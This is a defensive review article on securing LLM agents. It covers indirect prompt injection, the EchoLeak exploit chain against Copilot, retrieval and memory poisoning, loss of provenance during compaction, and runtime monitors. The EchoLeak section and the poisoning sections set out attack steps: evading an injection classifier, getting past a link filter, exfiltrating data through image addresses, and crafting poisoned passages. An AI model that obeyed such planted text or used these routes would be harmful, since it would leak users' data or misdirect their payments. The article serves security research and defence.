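# Assuring the whole run of an LLM agent: prompt injection, memory, tools and verifiable runtime guarantees

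## What an agent run is and what it means to assure one

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing and calling tools, which are functions that do things like search a mailbox, edit a file or send a payment. A layer of ordinary software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input and executes the tool calls it proposes, but can also refuse them. An agent usually acts with the permissions of the person who started it, but it reads much text that this person did not write, such as emails, web pages, documents and the output of other programs.

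That combination creates a security problem, because the model may obey a sentence from an outsider as if its user had written it. Security researchers have called this prompt injection since 2022. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes eleven attacks on real agent systems, many of which begin with prompt injection.

A run is everything an agent reads and does on one task, in order. The research literature calls this a trajectory. To assure an agent is to support a claim about every run it could have with reasons that another person can check. Someone deciding whether an agent may access a bank account needs such a claim.

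### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way.

1. The harness assembles the context: general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the working environment, and the user's request.
2. Software turns this text into one sequence of tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary. The model continues the sequence with tokens of its own.
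3. The new tokens amount either to a final message for the user or to a request for a tool call, with the tool's name and its arguments. The model executes nothing itself.
4. If there is a request, the harness executes the call, appends the request and its result to the context, and goes back to step 2.

The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call. A single turn can contain hundreds of calls. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, so a sentence from the third tool result is normally still in the prompt at the thirtieth. But when a conversation nears the model's token limit, Codex compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter version that includes an encrypted item only OpenAI's servers can read. After that, nobody can tell from the context alone which outside text remains in it, so the harness has to keep a separate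 record for auditors.

Text also enters the context through memory and retrieval. An agent with memory saves notes during one run, and the harness loads them in a later one. With retrieval, a search over a document store selects passages, and the harness adds them to the context. In both cases, the model reads text that was written earlier, perhaps for another purpose, alongside everything else in the context.

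Tools from third parties mostly reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents find and call tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the exchange. A client inside the harness first asks a server which tools it offers. The server returns each tool's name, description and expected parameters, and the harness puts these into the context at step 1. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the call to the server and passes the result back to the model. The server's operator therefore writes text that the model reads before any call and after each one.

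Codex confines its own shell tool in a sandbox, but the sandbox does not cover MCP tools, which have to supply their own guardrails. MCP also has no session that ties one call to the next. A server that needs continuity, for a shopping cart for instance, returns an identifier that the model has to include in later calls. Because each server receives only the calls made to it, the harness is the natural place, and often the only one, to observe the whole run.

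### No boundary between instructions and data

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the values separately, so the database engine never interprets a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting the same fix for prompt injection. He explains that a language model has no separate channels for commands and values, and only predicts the next token in a single sequence. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. Nothing in the model marks that text as something to score rather than obey.

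Harnesses attach roles to the parts of a prompt. In the interface that Codex uses, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant, from highest to lowest priority. Bolin describes a role as an indication of how much weight the content should have. Training gives the model a tendency to weight content this way, and developers can strengthen that tendency. They can also mark untrusted passages or run a detector over incoming text. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder, but warns readers about any product whose seller claims to "stop" prompt injection. He thinks the problem may never be completely fixed.

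A filter that removes whatever looks like an instruction would often remove instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. An agent has to follow a tool's documentation, for example, in order to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise issue 745 in a software project. The agent opens the issue, sees that it depends on another one, and summarises both. They argue that a helpful adjustment differs from an attack in the provenance of the text that prompted it (where it came from) and in how far the task has shifted. The model cannot reliably infer provenance from the text itself, because an attacker can word it however they like.

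The missing boundary is dangerous because of the agent's permissions. Security engineers call a component a confused deputy when it makes a request on behalf of somebody with fewer privileges. For example, the sender of an email cannot log in to the recipient's bank, but the recipient's agent can. If the agent acts on the email, the bank receives valid credentials and a well-formed order, and every access check passes because the agent is authorized to pay. Engineers can usually fix a conventional confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that a designer should account for the damage an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

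He also passes on a rule that Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista arrived at in an online discussion: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, the rule is safe but rather restrictive. An agent that reads mail from strangers would have no payment tool, so it could not pay an invoice that arrives by mail.

### The payment example

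*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs that show what a finer rule has to detect. Both come from the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted prompt injections. In both runs, the agent makes the same three calls in the same order.

| Call | Legitimate run | Attacked run |
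|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | The inbox holds a supplier's invoice | The inbox holds a planted instruction to "pay the March difference" |
| `get_transactions` | The history lists the supplier's account as a past counterparty | The same history |
| `send_money` | The money goes to the supplier's account | The money goes to an account named only in the email |

The last call does not distinguish the runs, because in each one it is a transfer to a valid account number. A per-action check, which allows or refuses one tool call without regard to the rest of the run, could cap the amount or require the payee to be on a fixed list. The cap would miss any theft below it. The list would catch this attack, but somebody has to maintain it by hand, and it blocks legitimate payments to anyone not yet on it.

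The legitimate and attacked runs differ in where the account number came from, which is visible in the trace, the recorded events of the run. Kekatos and colleagues define the trace as user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results, excluding the model's internal reasoning. In the legitimate run, the transaction lookup returned the payee's number before the transfer, but in the attacked run no lookup returned the account number.

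Their pair leaves out a third case, in which a new supplier sends a first invoice. The correct account number also appears only in an email, so provenance alone cannot distinguish this honest run from the attack. The trace cannot show which one occurred, so somebody has to ask the user.

### The four parts of an assurance claim

An assurance claim states that all runs of an agent satisfy a policy, the written rules that a run must follow. The claim has to cover all runs because an attacker can influence which run takes place. If a check works 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the other 1%, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out. A reader can judge such a claim only if it states the attacker's assumed powers, the trusted components, the policy, and the evidence. For the payment agent, most of this material comes from the work of Kekatos and colleagues.

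The attacker can send the user any email, and so can put any text in front of the model. It is prudent to assume that the attacker also knows the policy. The guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot make the harness record a lookup that the agent never issued, or take over the bank's lookup service. Kekatos and colleagues say that their rule protects against neither. Their rule also accepts any account that appears in the history as recipient or sender, so an attacker who once transferred a cent to the user would count as a known party. A careful claim must either assume that this has not happened or count only accounts that the user has paid before.

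The trusted components are the harness, its record of calls and answers, the bank's lookup service, and the monitor, which is code outside the model that reads the trace and can stop the next action. Security engineers call such a set the trusted computing base and try to keep it small. It should not include the model, because the same prompt can give different outputs and nobody can prove that a model will always apply a rule. Christodorescu and colleagues think that provable defences built on a base that includes a model are "perhaps impossible". The claim therefore has to hold for any call the model proposes.

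The policy for the payment agent could require the harness to execute `send_money` only if the payee's account number appeared in the result of a lookup that the agent issued earlier in the same run, or if the user has confirmed this payee and this amount. The policy specifies a lookup because an attacker can easily write an email line that looks like a bank record. It would still allow the agent to pay a known supplier twice or pay too much. About a fifth of the successful banking attacks that Kekatos and colleagues examined contained no call that their monitor classes as financial, so a rule about payees would not apply to them.

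The evidence is a replay of recorded runs, with no live agent. On AgentDojo banking runs by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the lookup rule flagged 403 of 576 successful attacks and 6 of 25 harmless runs. The replay shows what the monitor would have flagged in old logs, but not what an agent would do after a refusal or how many honest tasks would fail. It also didn't test the part of the policy about user confirmation, because the recorded runs contain no approvals. The evidence therefore supports a much weaker statement than the claim about "all runs". Supporting that claim would require an argument about the code, showing that every payment must pass through the check, that the check implements the rule, and that nothing else in the harness can move money.

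### Advisory and enforced controls

Many of the controls on today's agents could not appear in such an argument because they are only advice to the model. For example, a line in the system prompt might forbid payments to unfamiliar accounts. That line is in the same token sequence as the attacker's email, and both affect what the model does. Training the model to refuse such payments makes refusal more likely but does not guarantee it. Codex combines advice with enforcement. A message in the prompt describes the sandbox to the model, and the sandbox itself restricts what the shell tool can do even if the model ignores the message.

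Advice can also be addressed to programmers. The Model Context Protocol's tools page recommends that a human SHOULD always be able to deny tool calls. In technical standards, SHOULD marks something that an implementer may leave out for good reason, while MUST marks a requirement. Among other requirements, the page states that servers MUST validate inputs and implement access controls, but a client cannot tell from the protocol whether a server's programmer complied. The November 2025 edition, Model Context Protocol (2025), acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and leaves consent and access control to implementers.

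According to the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), many implementations of the protocol omit authentication entirely, and a server that a user has already approved can often change what it does without new approval. The agency tells organisations to add their own controls beyond those in the protocol's documentation.

An enforced control is code outside the model that an action has to pass through. In the payment agent, it would be a function in the harness that reads the payee from the proposed call, looks for that account in the recorded lookups, and refuses the call if the account is missing. The function would block the payment even if the email completely deceived the model. David C recommends deterministic safeguards like this, with no language model in them, ahead of attempts to keep hostile text out.

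Such code needs something definite to check, like the named payee field in `send_money`. An agent that operates the bank's website through clicks and keystrokes has no such field, and Christodorescu and colleagues consider it pointless to write policies at the level of clicks. The harness can guarantee that a request for confirmation reaches the user, but the protection then depends on whether the user reads it.

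### A programme for verifiable security

*Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Karim, Shanto and Bertino, 2026) makes the most explicit call to turn advice into enforcement. It argues that security has to become a verifiable property of the architectures, protocols and runtimes that govern agents. The argument starts from scale, since one agent may issue thousands of tool calls while a human operator reviews a handful. The paper focuses mainly on settings such as hospitals, finance and telecommunications, where regulations, technical standards or company policies already set out the intended behaviour.

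Lotfi and Karim divide the work into eleven research directions. Three concern the single agent (prompt injection, poisoned memory and the integrity of tools), and three concern groups of agents, including how identity and permission carry over when one agent delegates to another. Two deal with routers, the components that choose which model answers a request. The other three are the supply chain, auditability and the containment of whole trajectories, which is the focus of the paper's title. Tool protocols define which actions are available, and governing standards define which sequences of actions are permitted. Lotfi and Karim find no deployed mechanism that connects the two, even though a series of individually permitted actions can add up to a forbidden run.

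Lotfi and Karim's vision paper reports no experiments, and they disclaim complete solutions, so it supports a choice of direction but cannot show that the goal will be reached. The payment example also does not yet meet their standard. They object that existing monitors enforce hand-written properties that are not grounded in the policies governing the deployment. The payee rule is one such property. Researchers devised it because it separates two sorts of run in a benchmark, and no one has derived it from a bank's or a company's actual payment policy.

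## Instructions hidden in web pages, messages and retrieved documents

The attacker in the payment example has no access to the agent, so they email its user and wait for the agent to read the message. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, most work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing, such as a user trying to get round a chatbot's content rules. The paper showed that once an application passes web pages or emails to a model, an outsider can steer the model by writing text that the application is likely to fetch. The researchers demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion tools, and compared processing such text to running a stranger's code.

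### From planting to effect

The attacker first has to put text where an agent will read it. They can leave it on a web page or in a code repository and wait for a search to find it, or email it to the victim. Users sometimes copy a passage from the attacker's site and paste it into a chat themselves. The text can be hidden from people. Greshake and colleagues found that the Bing chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser followed instructions that a person viewing the page could not see. Microsoft (2025) mentions white text on a white background and non-printing characters, and warns that images, audio and video can also carry instructions. A short planted text can also direct the model to fetch longer instructions from elsewhere, which someone who inspects only the first page will miss.

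The model then has to act on the text. Greshake and colleagues observed that an attacker may only need to state a goal, because the model can work out the steps. A more capable model can therefore also be more useful to an attacker.

Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, since any text in a prompt is there to influence the output. The impact is usually a data leak or an action the user did not want. The model can leak data by writing a link to the attacker's server with the data in the web address. When the user clicks the link, the server logs the address. If the model embeds an image instead, the browser requests the address without a click. An agent with tools can leak data in other ways, such as by posting to a public code repository. An observer who can see whether the agent called a tool can learn one bit of information from that alone.

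The `send_money` call in the payment example may be such a route. If a transfer has a free-text reference field, an attacker who receives one cent can read whatever the agent wrote there, so a cap on the amount would not prevent that.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is a flaw that the security research group Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. Aim Labs reported it in January 2025, and Microsoft disclosed it in June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Microsoft's entry, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, describes an "Ai command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology rated it 7.5 because it judged that the damage stayed within the vulnerable component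 and did not affect data integrity. Both ratings are for an attack that requires no privileges and no action by the victim.

In its advisory, of which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) holds a copy, Microsoft stated that it had fully mitigated the flaw and that customers did not have to do anything. It listed the flaw as not exploited. The advisory does not explain how the attack worked, but Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the finders' account:

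1. The attacker emails an employee a long message with many sections, each headed with a routine office subject. If Copilot indexes long messages in pieces, one piece or another will match many of the questions the employee might ask.
2. Microsoft runs a classifier that should stop injections before they reach the model. The email gets past it because its instructions appear to address the human recipient and never mention an AI.
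3. The employee asks Copilot about one of those subjects. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material, and the model follows the instruction to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and write it into the address of an image.
4. Copilot removes links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter does not recognise an alternative notation for the same link.
5. The browser loads images only from approved domains. One of these hosts a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any address passed to it, so the request reaches the attacker's server after all.

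The email also contained an instruction not to cite it, which kept it out of the list of sources the employee would see. Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee only had to use Copilot normally, without opening the email or clicking on anything.

The classifier in step 2 is a statistical filter, and an attacker is likely to find wordings it misses. The defences in steps 4 and 5 were enforced controls, like the payment agent's payee check, and they failed because they did not cover every route.

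Ravia would rather have a rule about the data than one for each way it can leave. He calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source causes the model to draw on trusted data without the user's consent. A system that prevented this would not need to recognize every way to write a link. Aim Labs sells guardrails for such flaws, so it has an interest in the diagnosis, and Microsoft's entry confirms the flaw and its severity but not the individual steps. Still, the account is specific enough for an engineer to check each step. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* lists another Copilot flaw, also fully mitigated, that let an attacker disclose information. It classifies the flaw as command injection, a wider category than prompt injection.

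### Poisoned document stores

An attacker can also mislead a model without giving it any instruction. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from retrieved passages and may repeat a false claim that an attacker has put in one of them. A detector that looks for commands would miss such a claim.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions for such a passage. A typical retriever turns the question and every stored text into vectors, lists of numbers that lie close together when the meanings are similar, and selects the *k* texts closest to the question. The planted text must be among those *k* (the retrieval condition), and it must produce the attacker's answer when it is the only text the model gets (the generation condition). These conditions can conflict. For example, a text that only repeats the question will rank very high but won't produce the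 attacker's answer. *PoisonedRAG* therefore writes the planted text *P* in two parts, *P* = *S* ⊕ *I*, where ⊕ means joining the two. *I* carries the false answer, and *S* brings the whole text close to the question.

In one experiment, an attacker planted five texts for each target question in a store of 2,681,468 clean ones. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the model gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time, although the attacker could not see the store or query the retriever or the model. The size of the store offers little protection, because the planted texts compete only with the few passages relevant to the same question.

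The result dates from early 2024 and was obtained on models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, and later work has qualified it. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that the method works only if the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, found that earlier attacks weaken sharply in realistic systems. These systems cut documents into chunks before indexing them, which can separate the part of a planted text that gets it retrieved from the part that misleads the model. Users also rarely ask a question in the exact words the attacker expected, and slight rewording could halve the effect. But Hu and colleagues then trained a model to write texts that withstand both chunking and rewording. Under realistic conditions, these texts were up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier attacks at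 planting false answers, so testing a system only with the older attacks will overstate its safety.

Even the success rate itself is less clear than it looks. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, reran PoisonedRAG on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, with 100 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. They counted the answers that contained the attacker's false answer, as earlier studies had done. They also had a second language model judge whether each answer actually endorsed it. With one planted passage among the five retrieved, the results were:

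| Defence | Answers containing the false answer | Answers endorsing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 |
| TrustRAG, which filters passages and resolves conflicts between them | 60 | 11 |
| An instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence | 72 | 61 |

TrustRAG often made the model mention the false answer in order to reject it, so the usual count shows no benefit. The endorsement figures are not exact, because the judge was unsure about another nine undefended answers and ten defended ones, but the gap between the figures is much larger than that. The cautionary instruction made the results worse on both measures, which is a good reason to test advice to a model before relying on it.

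With five planted passages and no defense, 96 of 100 answers contained the false answer. TrustRAG reduced this to 32. A detector based on retrieval scores caught 59 of the 60 affected answers when one passage was planted, but none when five were.

Some attacks need only one document. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports success rates often close to 100% across 11 datasets and 11 models, mostly small open ones, using a single text that forces a fixed reply such as "Yes". Changing the search method may help. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested an attack that relied on a search returning several planted texts together. This happened in 38% of searches that used vectors alone, but in none that also used other signals of relevance. However, Hu and colleagues trained their generator to score well on both shared words and vector similarity, so mixed search is unlikely to stop every attack.

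In the payment example, an attacker can use poisoning to get around the lookup rule. Suppose the company keeps supplier details in a shared document store, and an attacker adds a page with a false account number for a real supplier. The agent searches for the supplier's bank details, finds the page and proposes a transfer. If the policy counts any search as a lookup, the monitor will allow the payment, because the number came from a search the agent made earlier in the same run. The policy therefore has to name the sources that count, and outsiders must not be able to write to any of them.

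### How often attackers try this

Researchers have demonstrated far more attacks than anyone has found in real use. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of websites with two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot. Google staff looked for known phrases from injection attacks, used the Gemini model to check whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial hits were harmless, because people who write about prompt injection quote examples of it.

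Many of the genuine injections were pranks, such as hidden instructions for an assistant to change its tone. Some site owners tried to improve AI summaries of their pages or to get assistants to recommend their business over competitors. Others tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and several sites with commands to delete the files on a visitor's machine. It thought the deletion example it examined was unlikely to work, and saw little sign that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods in published research.

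Between November 2025 and February 2026, detections in the malicious category rose by 32%. Google did not publish the number of malicious pages, so nobody can calculate from the rise how often a browsing agent will meet an attack. The search used Common Crawl, which leaves out most social media and all private mail. A search for known phrases would probably also have missed the EchoLeak email, which was written to look like a note to a colleague. Google's figures are evidence that crude attacks on the public web are increasing, but they are of very little use for predicting what will arrive in a payment agent's inbox, where the attacker can choose a victim and write for that victim alone.

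### Making the model harder to fool

These attacks are crude, which is a good argument for defences in and around the model. If most attackers copy known phrases, a model that has learned to disregard those phrases will defeat most attackers. Developers train models to rank instructions with examples in which a web page or tool result contradicts the user, and reward them for staying with the user's task. This training adds no overhead at run time and applies to wordings that no programmer listed.

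Marking untrusted text helps the model distinguish it from instructions. Microsoft's method, Spotlighting, has three variants. The harness can put a random delimiter before and after the text, insert a special character between all its words, or convert the whole text into an encoding such as base64. In each case, the system prompt explains the mark and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. An attacker who doesn't know the delimiter cannot easily fake the end of a passage, and a mark between all the words indicates the text's source throughout. The variants differ in how well they prevent injection and how much they interfere with the task.

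A classifier can examine incoming text before the model answers. Microsoft trains its classifier, Prompt Shields, on known injections in several languages and updates it as new techniques appear. Microsoft researchers have also built TaskTracker, which checks the model's internal activations for signs that the model has drifted from its task.

The best reason for all this work is that rules can't catch some of the harm that injections cause. If a planted text makes an agent give a slanted summary or recommend the wrong product, the output looks like an ordinary answer and gives the harness nothing definite to check against a rule. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences but calls deterministic detection of injections an open research problem. For some tasks, the only available defence may be to lower the probability that an injection succeeds.

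*Semantic Chameleon* tested five models on fifteen poisoning scenarios each. Even GPT-5.3, which had the best result, failed in seven scenarios, almost half. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in nine and Llama 4 in fourteen. The sample is too small to rank the first two, but the gap to Llama 4 suggests that the choice of model matters.

These tests use attacks prepared in advance, whereas a determined attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get round a model's rules. They got past most of the defences in the great majority of attempts. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates close to zero. A low rate on a fixed set of attacks therefore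 doesn't show that a defence will stop attacks adapted to it, and a buyer should ask who attacked the product, whether they knew how it worked, and how long they had.

### Why a low rate is not a guarantee

Even an accurate rate can mislead if it refers to a single attempt. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

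1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It passes 50% at 69 attempts. To keep the risk over 100 attempts to 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.01%.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the attacker's chance of success. An email that failed once will probably fail again if it is sent to the same model. But an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. An attacker can also send one email to each of 10,000 users and, at a 1% success rate, expect about 100 successes. Emails cost almost nothing, so the owner of a payment agent should not assume that an attacker will stop early.

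The same caution applies to system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. A success rate is hard to use without the number of attempts, because the rate per attempt and the rate over 100 attempts can be very different for the same model.

### Limiting what an agent can combine

Microsoft advises organisations to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it. The simplest way to contain it is to withhold something the attacker needs. Willison (2025), writing about EchoLeak, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three because it could read the employee's files, it retrieved mail from strangers, and the browser would load an image from an address the model had written.

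As a design rule, this means removing one of the three. An assistant for confidential files could go without outside mail, and one that reads the open web could go without the files. Designers often prefer to block the channels through which data can leave, since the agent can then still read everything it needs. After an earlier report of a leak through images, Microsoft blocked that technique in code. EchoLeak shows how hard it is to be sure that every such channel is blocked.

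The trifecta is a rule about stolen data, so it does not cover a payment agent that sends money to a thief without revealing anything. In 2025 Meta published a broader version, the Agents Rule of Two. Unless a human supervises the agent, it may have at most two of these three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. The payment agent has all three, because it reads strangers' mail, has access to the bank account and can make transfers. It would therefore need a human to approve its payments, or a design that splits the work between sessions.

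The rule is easy to apply before anyone has written a detailed policy, and it does not depend on how well the model resists injection. But two properties can be enough for an attack. An agent that reads web pages and can run commands might delete its user's files even if it has no access to confidential data, and the deletion commands that Google found were aimed at such agents. The systems that Zou and colleagues attacked could only answer questions using a poisoned store, but they still gave the answer the attacker had chosen.

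The payment agent has the same weakness if its owner removes `send_money` to comply with the rule, leaving it with only two of the properties. The user asks for the supplier's account number, the agent gives the false one from the attacker's page in the document store, and the user enters it on the bank's website to make the payment.

Counting properties also requires someone to recognise untrusted input. A company may trust its own document store even though outsiders, or a dishonest employee, can add pages to it. Untrusted text can also carry over between sessions. If an agent saves a note while reading a stranger's email and loads it in a later session that can make payments, the later session contains untrusted text even though its designer counted none.

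## Attacks that persist in memory, and binding memory to its origin

A saved note of this kind can carry a false account number past the payee check. Suppose a stranger emails the payment agent's user to say that one of the user's suppliers has changed banks. The agent has nothing to pay, so it proposes no transfer and the monitor has nothing to refuse. When the run ends, the agent saves a note that lists the company as a known supplier, with the new account number. A month later the real supplier sends an invoice, the user asks the agent to pay it, and the agent searches its notes for the account. If the policy counts that search as a lookup, the money goes to the stranger. The agent's owner might easily have written the policy that way, because it only has to exclude sources that outsiders can write to, and only the agent writes its notes.

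Security researchers call this memory poisoning. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that memory poisoning needs only one successful write, whereas an ordinary injection has to be in the context every time it takes effect.

### How a note gains authority

The model or the harness first decides to save something, and a model usually rewrites it as a short statement. The store keeps the statement until a later run retrieves it, and the agent then acts on it. Dash and colleagues distinguish four ways in which a write can start:

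- Text in the context tells the agent to remember something, and the agent saves it as given.
- The system prompt tells the agent to save anything important, and the model decides what qualifies.
- The conversation reaches the model's input limit or ends, and a model summarises it into memory.
- The agent finishes a task and saves the steps it took as a procedure for similar tasks.

In most of these cases, the attacker's text does not have to look like a command. Bank details are important to an agent that pays suppliers, so the model may save a false account number stated in a plain sentence. A model that summarises a conversation also tends to keep repeated claims, so the attacker can repeat the number in different wordings.

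The number usually gains authority, meaning permission to support an action, when a model rewrites it. An email can show that somebody claims to have a new account, but it should not be enough to justify a payment. If the note simply gives the number as the supplier's account, nothing in it shows that the claim came from an email. The store normally saves the note without checking it, and the harness later retrieves it into the context as something the agent already knows. The email is in the trace of an earlier run, so a monitor that reads only the current run cannot trace the number to its source.

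When the agent acts on the note, it can create more copies of the attacker's text. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes persistence, in which the original entry keeps coming back, from propagation, in which later writes put the attacker's text into new entries. If the payment agent pays the false account and saves a record of the payment, that record also contains the account number. The payment also appears in the bank's transaction history, so the lookup rule would then accept the attacker's account as a past counterparty, even if somebody deleted every note.

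### From planted records to ordinary text

*AgentPoison* (2024) describes an early attack on agent memory. The attacker writes a few records into the agent's memory or document store and chooses a trigger phrase. The attacker then optimises the phrase so that requests containing it have vectors in a small, separate region that also contains the planted records. Requests with the trigger retrieve those records, and other requests work normally. The attack requires no model training and worked on three different agents. According to Lotfi, Karim and colleagues, the planted records could make up less than 0.1% of the store. The attack is now mainly of historical interest, because it assumes that the attacker can write to the store directly and that the trigger will appear in a request.

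Later attacks have worked without write access to the memory. In MINJA, published in 2025, the attacker only sends queries to the agent, and the agent saves the resulting records itself. This endangers agents whose memory is shared by several users. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, rebuilt the attack on GPT-4.1 with a bank of past cases as the memory. The attack succeeded both when the agent searched the bank and when the harness loaded cases automatically.

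Dash and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot send queries either, and can only write web pages, emails or tool outputs that the agent will read. They identified nine weaknesses in models, prompts and agent architectures, such as the lack of any check on what the model decides to save before it enters the memory store. From these they derived six classes of attack and tested them on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. On average, 50.46% of the attacks succeeded. They count an attack as successful when the store ends up containing the attacker's text or a paraphrase of it, even if the agent takes no harmful action.

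Agents that wrote to memory and read from it more readily were easier to attack. Defences against prompt injection protected them only partly, since some of the attacks contain no instruction to detect. In one such attack, the attacker imitates the agent's own record of a past success, and the agent repeats the recorded procedure in later tasks.

Yang and colleagues measured what happens after an attacker's text is written to an agent's memory. They arranged tasks from AgentDojo into 155 sequences of up to 60 tasks each and added the attacker's text to a single tool result. The agent then continued with ordinary tasks, and the attacker did nothing further. They tested five memory systems that store information in different forms, such as extracted facts, linked notes and graphs. The attack succeeded to some extent against all five, but its success rate varied substantially. When a language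 model revised the attacker's text to suit each memory system, success rose by roughly 2% to 31%.

### Claims that lose their source

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, isolated the step at which a model turns a conversation into notes. They made 350 pairs of conversations, seven from each of 50 recorded agent conversations about airlines, shops and telephone services. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but the user stated it in one, while it came only from a tool or the assistant in the other. Both were followed by the same task, which required an action that only the user's own statement could authorise.

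Seven models each wrote notes in seven ways, giving 49 configurations. In 48 of them, some notes gave a claim more authority than its source had. Averaged over all configurations, the models raised the authority of 17.8% of the claims that the user had not made, left out 74.0%, and kept only 8.2% with their source intact. Among the claims that reached memory, about two thirds had gained authority.

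The researchers then gave seven models a prepared note and the later task. They counted how often the agent took the action when the user had authorised it and when the user had not.

| What the note contained | Action taken without authority | Action taken with authority |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim, with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
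| The claim, its source in words and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

When the models saw only the claim, they acted on it about half of the time, regardless of who had made it. Describing the source in words helped a little, and a separate label helped far more. But a model could still ignore the label, and GPT-5.4 mini took the forbidden action in 33.1% of cases when the note carried a correct label but no description of the source. For a payment agent, code in the harness should read the label as well.

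In an end-to-end test, with another model assigning the labels, forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, and the agent completed 140 permitted actions instead of 139. The test covered only one combination of models, and about 0.6% of the labels gave a note too much authority. An attacker could look for wordings that cause such mistakes.

### Permissions and prohibitions in compaction

Text can also lose its source within a single run, when the harness compacts a long conversation into a model-written summary. The summary can leave out the user's prohibitions too. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which summaries kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. If the payment agent's user began by asking it never to pay a new account without permission, the summary may have dropped that instruction by the time an unfamiliar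 invoice arrives.

Extracting the constraints in a separate pass and pinning them in the context preserved most of them. Shah and Kathrotia suspect the loss comes from rewriting the conversation rather than shortening it. On a coding benchmark, agents solved as many tasks with placeholders for old tool results as with summaries.

Compaction can also create a permission that the user never gave. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, studied this in Progent, a defence in which a model turns the user's request into a policy and ordinary code enforces it on each tool call. Progent treats the latest user message as the request, but Claude Code and Codex inserted the compaction summary as a user message in all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded. If the summary includes an account number from a stranger's document, Progent can therefore treat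 that number as part of the user's request.

Progent normally writes its policy once, at the first request, and a later summary cannot change it. Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new policy for each request, because the agent completed only 7 of 60 follow-up tasks with a fixed policy, compared with 41 with new policies.

One of their tests resembles the payment example. The user gives the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The attacker wrote the notice, which states a different account number as plain data. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. Policies that GPT-4o wrote from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases, and those that GPT-5.5 wrote did so in 59%. Policies written from the user's own words never allowed it. An agent acting under the policies written from summaries paid the attacker in 33 of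 80 runs.

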